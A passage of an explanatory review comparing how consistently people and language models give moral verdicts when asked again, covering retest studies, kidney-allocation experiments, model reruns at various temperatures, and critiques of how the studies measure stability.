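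Moral views that matter to people in real life may be steadier than their verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas. Luttrell and Togans (2021) tracked attitudes towards 19 topics in five longitudinal studies and found that people's attitudes were more stable when they saw them as moral. This held after the researchers controlled for how certain people were and how important the topic was to them, though the effect varied by topic. People probably draw less on settled convictions when they judge a stranger's choice in a jungle hostage crisis than when they give an opinion they have defended for years.

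Whatever its cause, the instability matters when researchers use a single sacrificial dilemma to classify a person as *utilitarian*, meaning willing to do whatever has the best overall consequences, as they sometimes do. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that about one participant in seven would get opposite classifications a week apart. They see this as a problem for philosophers too, who test moral theories against verdicts on particular cases. Professional philosophers might be more consistent than the public, but this study did not include a group of them.

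### Two correlations of 0.66

In the one earlier study, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017) had 122 adults answer yes or no to five sacrificial dilemmas, and then again at least eight days later. They averaged each person's five answers in each session and correlated the two sets of averages. The correlation was the same, 0.66, but they drew a much more positive conclusion from it, describing people's judgments as highly consistent.

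Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong computed a correlation for each dilemma and averaged the six correlations. Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's answers before computing a correlation, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Someone who says yes only to the first two of five dilemmas in one session and only to the last two in the next has reversed four verdicts, but the average is the same in both sessions.

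As with Contreras's averages, a correlation of 0.66 between averages normally implies a lower one for each single dilemma. How much lower depends on what the dilemmas have in common. If the only stable part of people's answers was a general willingness to sacrifice one person for several, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.66 / (5 − 4 × 0.66), or about 0.28, for a single dilemma. If the only stable part was instead each person's reaction to the particular story, averaging would not raise the correlation, so it would be 0.66 for a single dilemma too. The actual value is presumably between the two.

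If Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had averaged each person's six ratings before correlating them, their result would have been between 0.66 and 0.92. So the equal figures don't show that the two groups were equally stable. Participants in the earlier study may have been less consistent on individual dilemmas, though yes-or-no answers also tend to give lower correlations than a seven-point scale because they don't record how strongly someone leans.

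Both studies can be right, because one person can be more willing than another to sacrifice a life in both weeks, even though either of them might change their verdict on Footbridge. Helzer and colleagues were interested in that general willingness. But a user who asks a language model about one dilemma gets a single verdict, so the reversal rates are much more relevant for comparing models with people.

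### Stability of the tendencies behind a verdict

People can also give the same verdict for different reasons. Someone who refuses to push the man off the footbridge may respect the rule against killing, care little about how many people die, or prefer not to act whatever the situation. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews research with the CNI model, which separates these tendencies using four versions of each dilemma.

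In one example, a hospital director has to decide whether to give an infected student a drug that will stop a virus from spreading but will also kill her. In one version the virus is deadly to children and older people, while in another it only causes severe stomach cramps. The other two versions swap action and inaction, so the student will die unless the director lets her leave quarantine for treatment at home, which risks spreading the virus. Again, the virus is deadly in one version and only unpleasant in the other.

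From the pattern of answers, the model estimates three probabilities. *C* is the probability that a person follows the consequences. *N* is the probability that they follow the moral norm when consequences have not decided the matter. *I* is the probability that they choose inaction when neither has. For a harmful act that a norm forbids but whose benefits exceed its costs, as in Footbridge, the probability of choosing to act is:

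$$P(\text{act}) = C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$$

With invented values of 0.2 for *C*, 0.5 for *N* and 0.6 for *I*, this comes to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.36. A person's verdict may therefore change because one or more of the three tendencies has changed, or by chance even if none has.

Luke and Gawronski estimated these parameters for the same American online workers twice, a month apart. Gawronski and Ng report that the retest correlation was 0.81 for *C* (concern for consequences) and 0.84 for *N* (concern for norms), but only 0.41 for *I* (reluctance to act). People's reluctance to act may still be quite stable, because the estimates of *I* were much noisier. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the items in one sitting are with each other, was 0.53 for *I* the first time and 0.37 the second. Even if people had not changed at all, noise of that size would limit the retest correlation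 to about $\sqrt{0.53 \times 0.37}$, or 0.44, which is only slightly higher than the observed 0.41.

For *C* and *N* the same calculation gives limits of 0.71 and 0.76, and the observed correlations are higher than both. Alpha evidently underestimates the reliability of these scores, because it counts a person's particular reaction to one story as noise even if they have the same reaction a month later. The reaction may recur because it reflects how they see the case or because they remember what they answered, and we can't tell which from the correlations.

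These correlations are for parameters that each summarize all of a person's answers to a standard set of 24 or 48 CNI dilemmas, so many individual verdicts could change without much effect on *C* or *N*. Although the correlations are higher than 0.66 after a month instead of a week, they don't show that people's verdicts are more stable than Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found.

### Moral questionnaires over months and years

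Sacrificial dilemmas are hard by design, so one might expect people to waver over them more than over other moral questions. Rehren expected this too, and the data did not bear it out. The retest correlations that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected for other moral measures range from 0.44, for an interview about moral reasoning, to 0.82, for one scale of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Their own 0.66 is near the middle. (The thesis adds a questionnaire about cooperation, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.87 after a month.)

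How consistently people answer the same questionnaire depends on who takes it. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks how far people endorse principles such as fairness and loyalty. Among 123 students who took it twice, about five weeks apart, the correlations between their first and second scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.82. Among 137 people with an average age of 53, who retook it after a month, they ranged from 0.46 to 0.75. A comparison between a language model and people could therefore lead to different conclusions depending on which group is used.

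*Was Aristotle right about moral decision-making?* (2025) reports retest correlations of 0.37 to 0.70 over two months for the ten components of a practical wisdom questionnaire. Noise within a session does not explain the low figures, because people's answers in one session agreed well with each other, with internal reliabilities between 0.75 and 0.93. A mood or a way of reading the questions that affected a whole session and then passed would produce this pattern, but some people may also have really changed in two months.

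*Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments* (Faiciuc, 2025) suggests that people's earlier answers can affect their later ones. Faiciuc gave 179 people a bridge dilemma repeatedly, raising and lowering the number of lives at stake. Most were consistent, but 24.6% either switched at some threshold or showed *hysteresis*, meaning their answer to a given number depended on which numbers came before. This is not a strict retest because the question kept changing, and switching at a threshold can be reasonable.

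In *To kill or not to kill*, Ni, Burns and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 studies of instruments for measuring life-and-death moral decisions. They judged only two of the instruments psychometrically sound, and both cover a narrow part of moral decision-making.

The longest comparison comes from 127 people who answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire three times, with gaps of about two and a half years and then one year. Rehren reanalyzed their answers to its moral statements, such as whether it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money. Depending on the foundation, people reversed 13% to 20% of their verdicts over the longer gap and 10% to 15% over the shorter one, compared with 14% for sacrificial dilemmas after one week. If moral views drifted steadily, two and a half years should produce far more reversals than a week, even allowing for the different questions and participants.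 Here too, people tended to move back towards their earlier answers. The slope was −0.32, which by the same formula means that about 64% of the variance in the changes over two and a half years was temporary.

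## People who choose the same kidney recipient again

To learn how often a person would give each verdict, researchers need to ask that person the same question many times. Two studies by a group based mostly at Duke University did this by repeatedly asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Dickerson and colleagues have also given this kind of choice to language models.

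Boerstler and colleagues, in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, invited people from Prolific to as many as ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of fictional patients. Study One described patients by the decades of life they would gain, child dependents, drinking before diagnosis and past serious crimes. Study Two used years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, expected weekly work hours and obesity. Most pairs were random, but six appeared in every session, once each in Study One and twice each in Study Two. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left to make repeated pairs harder to recognize.

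The researchers analyzed only people who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 in Study One and 52 in Study Two. Study Two had about 18 usable answers per person for each repeated pair. They measured consistency by the *modal share* (which they call response stability), the fraction of a person's answers to a pair that match that person's most frequent answer. It cannot fall below 50%, because one of the two patients always gets at least half of the choices.

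Three of the repeated pairs in Study Two were uncontroversial, with more than 99% of all answers favoring the same patient. The average modal share on these was between 99.0% and 99.6%. On the three controversial pairs it was 86% to 88%:

| Controversial pair | Split of all answers | Average modal share | Mean time for a person's usual choice | Mean time for the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
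| First | 63% to 37% | 85.8% | 10.0 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| Second | 53% to 47% | 86.4% | 9.1 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| Third | 72% to 28% | 87.9% | 9.1 seconds | 12.4 seconds |

People's modal shares on the controversial pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 46% never reversed a verdict between the first two sessions, but participants had only one chance per dilemma to do so, and nearly everyone contradicts themselves at least once when asked enough times.

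The 12% to 14% of answers that went against a person's usual choice and the 14% of verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas that reversed in a week measure different things, though the numbers are similar. The first is the share of answers that differ from the person's usual one, and the second is the chance that two answers from the same person differ. For the same person, the second is normally higher.

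In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger study with five sessions, about two days apart on average. They analyzed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Eight features described each patient, and as before, six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. In two of these pairs, seven features favored one patient and one favored the other. In two more, two features favored each patient and the other four were tied. In the last two, four features favored each patient. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, and were most consistent on the seven-to-one pairs.

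### Why close calls flip more

Both teams analyzed the choices with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each patient a priority score, the sum of their features multiplied by the weights that a particular person puts on them. The log-odds of choosing patient A then equal the difference between the two scores:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = s_A - s_B$$

Solving for the probability gives $P(A) = 1/(1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)})$. This is the softmax formula for two options at temperature 1, so a person whose choices fit the model chooses between patients the way a language model samples a one-token answer.

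The first controversial pair shows how a close decision arises. The patients below come from Study Two, but the weights are invented.

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Weight | Effect on $s_A - s_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 | 0.3 per year | +1.5 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 | 1.2 each | +1.2 |
| Years on waiting list | 5 | 7 | 0.6 per year | −1.2 |
| Weekly work hours | 10 | 30 | 0.05 per hour | −1.0 |
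| Obesity | Normal weight | Overweight | −0.3 per level | +0.3 |

The effects add up to 0.8, so this person chooses A 69% of the time, and two of their answers will conflict about 43% of the time. In one of the uncontroversial pairs, every feature either favors the same patient or is equal. With the same weights, the effects there add up to 6.3, so the person would choose the other patient about once in 550 times.

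Close calls would also flip more often if people chose without randomness but their weights shifted from day to day. Suppose this person always picks the higher-scoring patient, but time on the waiting list matters twice as much to them on Thursday as it did on Monday. The difference in score goes from 0.8 to −0.4, and the person switches from A to B. In the uncontroversial pair, such a shift could change the choice only if the person began to count something like extra years of life against a patient.

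The data fit this picture fairly well. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights and found that the modal share on controversial pairs rose with the difference in scores (correlation 0.43). The amount of information seems to matter much less. One uncontroversial pair differed in all five features, as the controversial pairs did, but its modal share was 99.0%. Keswani and colleagues also found that choices were less stable when the scores were closer, and among people who spread their weights over more features.

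The method may slightly exaggerate these correlations. When a person answers erratically, the fitted model has small weights, which make every pair look like a close call for that person. Keswani and colleagues used the fitted weights to measure difficulty without adjusting for this. Boerstler and colleagues largely avoided the problem by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, but they fitted the weights to all of a person's answers, including those whose stability they wanted to explain. Neither problem affects the contrast between 99% on uncontroversial pairs and 86% on controversial ones, because it doesn't depend on a fitted model.

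### Slow answers and forced choices

On all three controversial pairs, people took longer when they went against their usual choice, by between 1.4 and 4.6 seconds on average. Those answers should have been quick if carelessness caused most of the flips. People also looked no more consistent when the analysis was restricted to slower answers. The average modal share over all six pairs was 93.1% for all answers and 92.1% for those that took at least nine seconds. Study Two also asked people to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials on any repeated pair, so slips of the mouse explain very few of the flips.

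Both teams discarded unusually slow answers as outliers. Slow answers were more often inconsistent, so the published figures may slightly understate how often people change their choices.

Some people may have had no settled verdict to report. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, examined interviews in which 20 people talked through three kidney choices each. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, and eight did so on at least two of the three choices. One participant, choosing between a patient with a dependent and 10 more years to live and a patient with no dependents and 20 more years, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The count of 18 probably overstates indecision, because it includes hedging and self-correction, which are common whenever people think aloud. But Flanigan and Si also cite earlier kidney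 experiments in which participants often said they were undecided when given that option.

Flanigan and Si object that the Bradley–Terry model treats such conflict as noise. In the worked example, considerations worth 3.0 favor A and considerations worth 2.2 favor B, a difference of 0.8. Two patients who are alike except that one could work 16 more hours a week also differ by 0.8, so the model again predicts a 69% chance of choosing the higher-scoring patient. A person could be torn over the first pair and hardly care about the second, but the formula uses only the difference in scores. Flanigan and Si propose recording the support for each side separately and letting people report indecision.

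The kidney surveys made participants pick a recipient even when they could not decide. A prototype had a "Flip a coin" button, but the designers left it out of the survey, according to *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed data from the same Duke project. Some undecided participants may therefore have chosen at random.

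### Random noise or a change of mind

Keswani and colleagues report that the instability increases with the difficulty of the pair, the complexity of a person's decision process and the time the person takes to decide. They therefore argue that it has to do with how people think and is not just "random noise".

These associations rule out noise that affects every pair equally, as accidental clicks would, but they are much weaker evidence against chance in general. In the worked example, fixed weights with a random draw produce conflicting answers on the hard pair and almost none on the easy one. Shifting weights without a random draw produce the same pattern. Long response times don't rule out chance either, since someone can agonize for 14 seconds and then pick almost at random.

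Trends over time are more informative, because chance that works the same way in every session cannot produce them. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs. Models from sessions further apart tended to agree less, but the correlation was only −0.12. This suggests that people's preferences did drift over the days of the study, but that drift accounted for little of the difference between the models.

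The researchers then split people at the median twice, once by the stability of their answers to the repeated pairs and once by the stability of their fitted models:

| Answers | Fitted models | People | What happened across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, from a more complex starting point |
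| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They used many features, and the weights kept shifting |

"Unstable" here means below the median, so about half of the people would be in the unstable groups no matter how consistent everyone was.

People in the first two groups, whose answers were already stable, simplified their decisions as the study went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have been getting tired and ignoring information, or that they may have been learning what they cared about, in which case their later choices are the better guide to their views. The choices would look the same either way. But simplification is a poor explanation for most of the flips, because the two groups that changed their answers most showed no clear simplification.

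The fourth group is the most likely to have really changed its moral priorities, but its results are also the hardest to interpret. Keswani and colleagues report that these people's weights moved further from session to session, with a correlation of 0.74 between session number and total shift. However, the total is a sum of squared changes, so it can only grow, even for someone who answers at random. Weights fitted to 60 noisy answers will also vary more than weights fitted to 60 consistent ones. A model trained on this group's first session predicted their later choices less and less well, which is stronger evidence of drift. The same happened after training on the third and fourth sessions, but not clearly after the second. Increasing carelessness could also have caused this decline.

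Boerstler and colleagues tried to separate changes in how people decide from the imprecision of fitting a model to one session. They simulated participants who followed a strict rule, such as always favoring whoever had waited longer and using the other features only to break ties. In Study Two, models fitted to different sessions agreed on 88.6% of all possible pairs for the simulated participants and 79.6% for the real ones. The researchers take this gap as evidence that people change how they decide. But the simulated participants were consistent even when the choice was close. A person whose weights stayed constant but who chose with the randomness the Bradley–Terry model describes would also score below 88.6%, and the study did not simulate such a person.

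They also report that models of different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, so people seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with others. The true gap is probably larger, because the models of the same person were noisier. Each used only one session, while the models of different people used all of each person's sessions.

So most of the instability could be chance that mainly affects close calls, and a little could be drift, but researchers cannot confirm this from choices alone. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) concerns the human ratings that companies use to train language models. It separates genuine preferences from *non-attitudes*, where people answer without having a view, and *constructed preferences*, which people form while answering. Someone with a non-attitude and someone halfway through forming a preference can give the same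 series of answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons. Even that may not be enough, because the people with the most stable answers in their study said they used more features than their choices reflected.

### Two answers in the same session

When a person sees the same pair twice in one session, only minutes pass between the two answers, so there is little time for their mood to change or for a good argument to persuade them. This is the nearest human equivalent to sending a language model the same query twice in a row, although the person sees dozens of similar pairs in between and may recognize the repeated one.

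In Study Two, Boerstler and colleagues repeated pairs within sessions to test this kind of stability, and Keswani and colleagues used the same design. Neither paper reports the within-session result separately. Both pool all of a person's answers to a pair and give the share that match that person's most common answer. Sheraz and colleagues also use a single pooled score.

The pooled figure can't replace the missing one because it combines contradictions within a session with changes of mind between sessions. Suppose two people each see the same pair twice in each of ten sessions. The first chooses A once and B once in every session. The second chooses A both times in the first five sessions and B both times in the last five. Both have a modal share of 50%, but the first contradicts themselves in every session, while the second changes their mind only once, between sessions. Rerunning an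 unchanged model could produce the first pattern but not the second.

Pooling also gives very little weight to consistency within a session. Twenty answers form 190 pairs, only 10 of which contain two answers from the same session. Study Two's 86% to 88% therefore measures almost entirely consistency between sessions on different days over two weeks.

Keswani and colleagues have put their data online, so other researchers could probably calculate how often people change their choice of patient within a session and between sessions. If the two rates were equal, momentary noise would be enough to explain the instability. A higher rate between sessions would show how much moods, learning and real changes of mind add to that noise.

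## How often models change a moral verdict between runs

Language models repeat most of their moral verdicts when rerun, and the changes come mainly from a minority of contested cases. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts dated from January to March 2025, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. Four models from late 2024 and early 2025 judged every post three times at temperature 0.4. Each time, they chose one of five verdicts (the narrator is at fault, the other person is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information) and then explained it in a paragraph.

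| Model | Same verdict in all three runs | Implied disagreement between two runs | Verdicts flipped by small edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.1% | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.8% | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.2% | 6.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 86.6% | 8.9% | 8.2% |

When three runs are not unanimous, they nearly always split two against one, so two of the three pairs of runs disagree. The implied rate of disagreement between two runs is therefore two-thirds of the share of posts without a unanimous verdict.

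These models would probably have changed more verdicts at temperature 1, the default Dickerson and colleagues used in their kidney study. Suppose a model gives the less likely of two one-token verdicts 10% of the time at temperature 1. The softmax formula implies it would give that verdict about 4% of the time at temperature 0.7 and 0.4% at 0.4. Studies of repeated runs use temperatures from 0 to 2, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

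The small edits removed a sentence, or changed or added a trivial detail, such as a remark about warm weather. They flipped 7.5% of verdicts overall. Noise accounts for less of this than Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest. They regard the flips as largely within the noise because 4% to 13% of posts drew conflicting verdicts with no edit. But a flip means that one answer to the edited post differs from the majority of three earlier answers, and another run on the unedited post would differ from that majority no more often than two runs differ from each other. Rerunning could therefore explain all of DeepSeek V3's flips, but it explains at most 2.6 of the 7.3 percentage points for GPT-4.1, so most of GPT-4.1's flips came from the edits.

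### Measuring the spread of answers

Three runs say little about any single post, because a model that is evenly torn between two verdicts will still give the same one three times in a quarter of cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore collected 15 answers per model on a random 200 posts and computed the *normalized entropy*, a measure of how widely the answers spread over the available verdicts:

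$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible verdicts, in this case five, and $p_k$ is the share of answers that gave verdict $k$. A verdict that never occurs adds nothing to the sum. The result is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if all five verdicts are equally common.

Suppose that a model blames the other person in 12 of 15 runs and no one in the remaining three. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2:

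- $-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.500$
- $\ln 5 \approx 1.609$
- $NE \approx 0.500 / 1.609 \approx 0.31$

A split of 14 to 1 gives 0.15, and an even split between two verdicts gives 0.43.

The average was 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5 and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. The average alone doesn't show how many posts are contested. DeepSeek would average about 0.157 if one answer in 15 differed from the rest on every post, or if its answers split evenly on 36% of the posts and were perfectly consistent on the others.

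Entropy did help to predict which verdicts would flip when the researchers edited a post. These edits included more drastic ones, such as retelling the story in the third person. The main text reports correlations between entropy and flip rate from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, while the abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71. The lower figures are safer because they come from an analysis that calculated entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1. If the same run counts towards both measures, a single odd answer can raise both. GPT-4.1 may have the lowest correlation because its entropy was close to zero on most posts, so it varied little.

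When the story was rewritten, the predicted chance that a model's verdict would flip was 35% to 55% for a post whose verdicts had an entropy of 0.4 across runs, and 15% to 25% for one with an entropy of 0.05. So even when a model gives the same verdict on nearly every run, rewriting the story changes it fairly often. Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one flipped 2.7 times as often as verdicts that blamed one side.

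Entropy doesn't account for what the verdicts mean. Two models can have the same entropy when one switches between blaming the other person and blaming no one, and the other switches between blaming the narrator and blaming the other person. The first model clears the narrator every time, but the second would give two users opposite answers about whether the narrator was at fault.

### A hundred runs of the same choice

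Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite whom a robot should help first. In one scenario, a hotel robot can lead either one wheelchair user or three out of a burning building. They tested nine scenarios in four languages with four styles of prompt, for 144 combinations per model. They ran each combination 100 times at temperature 0.7, and all 100 answers were identical in 52.4% of the 576 combinations across the four models.

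Unanimity is far harder to achieve over 100 runs than over three, so this result is not necessarily much worse than 96.1%. If each run has a 1% chance of giving the less common answer, three runs will agree 97% of the time and 100 runs only 37% of the time. A hundred identical answers are also much stronger evidence of consistency than three, because they put the probability of the other answer below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

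The share of cases in which all 100 runs gave the same answer varied by dilemma and by model. It was 70.3% for choices between many people and few, about 47% for choices between people of higher and lower status, and 40.1% for choices between a younger person and an older one. By model, it ranged from 32.6% for Mistral Large to 63.9% for GPT-4o. The temperature was the same throughout, so it can't explain these differences.

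The order of the options may have inflated the agreement. Option A was always the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status, so a model that tended to choose A would have looked morally consistent. That tendency can't explain all the agreement, because 64 of the 302 unanimous cases were for B. But Ng and Kasneci did not repeat the experiment with the options fully swapped.

GPT-4o often repeated its verdict within a scenario, but it favored the lower-status person in one scenario and the higher-status person in another. When a homeless patient and a CEO both needed a rehabilitation session, it chose the homeless patient in all 100 runs in 9 of the 16 combinations of language and prompt. When a celebrity and an ordinary traveler both needed a new ticket, it chose the celebrity in all 100 runs in 14 of the 16 combinations.

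### Spread across runs and spread across people

Dickerson and colleagues compared the spread of model answers with the spread of human answers, using 14 pairs of kidney patients from an earlier experiment. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependent children. The models all dated from 2024 or the first half of 2025. The researchers gave each model all 14 pairs in a single conversation, with its earlier answers still in context, and repeated the conversation 60 times at temperature 1.

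The share of a model's answers that went against the more common choice for a pair ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B (two answers out of 840) to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Among people, the share was 17.31%.

The human figure measures disagreement between people who each answered once, so it doesn't show that people are less consistent than the models. The minority share would be 17% if 83% of people always chose one patient and 17% always chose the other, but also if every person had a 17% chance of choosing the less popular patient each time they answered.

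A short formula separates the two kinds of spread. Let $p_i$ be the probability that person $i$ chooses patient A, and $\bar{p}$ the average of these probabilities. Then for any one pair of patients:

$$2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \overline{2p_i(1-p_i)} + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

The chance that two randomly chosen people disagree is the sum of two terms. The first is the chance that one person gives two different answers when asked twice, averaged over everyone. The second comes from lasting differences between people. When one model is rerun with a fixed prompt, the second term is zero, so all the variation in its verdicts is self-contradiction.

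A minority share of 17.31% means that two people disagree at most 29% of the time. This experiment therefore shows only that the chance of one person contradicting themselves is between 0% and 29%. On one of the controversial pairs in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, for example, 28% of answers went against the majority, but people went against their own usual choice only about 12% of the time.

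Dickerson and colleagues anticipate the objection that comparing one model with many people is unfair. They say they are testing whether a system that many people consult gives the range of answers people would give, not treating the model as a population, so disagreement between people is the right standard. They also tested whether models could imitate particular people. Given 20 of a person's past choices, GPT-4o became less accurate at predicting that person's next 20, falling from 60.5% to 57.2%. A simple decision tree fitted to the same 20 choices reached 76.6%, so the choices did contain usable information about the person.

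Models, like people, can each be consistent and still disagree with each other. One pair consisted of a 32-year-old with two children and an 18-year-old with none, neither of whom drank. GPT-4o chose the 18-year-old every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the 32-year-old 97% of the time. DeepSeek R1 was divided, choosing the 18-year-old in 65% of runs. Pooling the three models' answers would produce a wide spread, but most of it would come from differences between models.

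The low variation between runs also depends on keeping the procedure fixed. When the researchers asked about each pair in a new conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku's usual choice of patient changed on 5 of the 14 pairs, Gemini 2.0 Flash's on 4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's on none.

### Temperature in the kidney study

Dickerson and colleagues also ran the 14 pairs ten times per model at temperatures 0 and 2. Their appendix lists how often each model chose each patient, and adding up the less common choices gives these shares:

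| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.9% | 6.2% | Gibberish |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.0% | 6% to 7% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.4% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.1% | 3.6% |

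For GPT-4o at temperature 1, the main text gives 2.98%, but the appendix shows only one minority answer in 840, so one of the two figures must be wrong. The figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro is a range because a misprint makes two shares add up to 110% instead of 100%.

Five of the nine models still gave conflicting answers at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers varied about twice as much at temperature 0 as at temperature 1. At temperature 0, they split five to five between the 18-year-old and the 32-year-old, and three to seven on four other pairs. The repeated three-to-seven split could occur if three of the ten conversations diverged early and their earlier answers influenced the later ones, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm this.

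The results don't reliably show how temperature itself affects verdicts. In one pair, both patients were 32 and had two children, but one had one drink a day and the other had two. GPT-4o chose the heavier drinker every time at temperature 0, the lighter drinker every time at temperature 1, and the heavier drinker every time at temperature 2. Six of the nine models reversed in this way on the same two pairs. Temperature alone can't change which short answer is most likely, so something else probably differed between the batches, perhaps the order of the patients in the prompt or the labels in the table.

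### Answers on a rating scale

Some researchers ask models for a rating instead of a choice, which makes consistency harder to judge. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2024) gave 15 models from 2023 and 2024 the nine statements of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Five statements concern helping strangers at a cost to oneself, and four concern harming some people for the greater good. Each model rated its agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, ten times under each of six differently worded instructions, at temperature 0.5. The researchers then calculated the standard deviation of each model's ratings on each group of statements. They judged 25 of the 30 results consistent.

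This is a loose test. The researchers set the cutoff by looking at a histogram. The measurements they accepted had standard deviations of up to 1.85, and the ones they rejected started at 2.28. Picking numbers from 1 to 7 at random would give a standard deviation of 2.0, so some of the accepted measurements were nearly as scattered as random answers.

The standard deviation also combines changes between runs with the effects of wording and real differences between statements. A model that always rated two of the harm statements 1 and the other two 7 would have a standard deviation of 3 and fail the test, even though it never changed an answer. The 25 out of 30 figure is therefore a poor measure of how often a rerun changes a rating.

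*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral reasoning about healthcare, better isolates the effect of rerunning a question. Nineteen model configurations answered each question ten times under identical conditions. The modal share, meaning the share of the ten answers that went to the most common option, had a median across the models of between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. Ten random answers on a five-point scale would have an average modal share of about 38%, because some option comes out ahead by luck, so the paper's chance level of 20% is too low. The models were still well above 38%.

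Models' ratings change more often than their verdicts because even a move from 5 to 6 counts as a change. The same was true of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants.

### Newer models

Most of these models are now well over a year old. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer ones on 20 moral dilemmas, mostly in July and August 2026. Every query was a new conversation at temperature 1. For three of the models, Huang later sent identical prompts again and checked whether the answers matched:

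| Model | Time between queries | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two weeks | 98.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Four weeks | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 to 14 days | 85.6% |

This is the closest of these designs to a human retest, because time passes between the two answers. But the provider could have changed the model in the meantime, so sampling may not explain all of the 14.4% of answers that changed for GPT-5.6 Luna. The newest of the three models was the least consistent, but three are too few to show a trend. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) found that eight recent models, run at temperature zero, repeated 91.7% to 98.6% of their choices after three to four weeks, though each model wrote its own version of the dilemma.

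A model can answer consistently across reruns without having a settled view. With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to answer "no" both when Huang asked whether it approved of an action and when Huang asked whether it opposed the same action. Rerunning only one version of the question would not have revealed this. The model scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 would mean answering "no" to everything, though the exact figure is uncertain because many of its replies did not fit the required format.

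Huang also measured how sharply each model's verdicts follow its general stance. Separate rating questions placed each model's stance on a dilemma, $\theta$, between −1 and 1. Leaving out the bias from wording, the probability of a verdict in favor of the action with the better consequences is then:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta/s}}$$

A small $s$ means that even a slight leaning produces the same verdict nearly every time. The fitted values ranged from 0.03 to 0.95, although every model ran at temperature 1. With a slight leaning of $\theta = 0.1$, the lowest value gives a 97% chance of the favored verdict and the highest a 53% chance. Two answers would disagree 7% of the time at the lowest value and 50% at the highest. These fits pool several wordings of each question, so $s$ reflects differences in wording as well as variation between reruns. Still, the differences in $s$ may explain why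 two models at the same temperature can differ so much in consistency.

### Reasoning before the verdict

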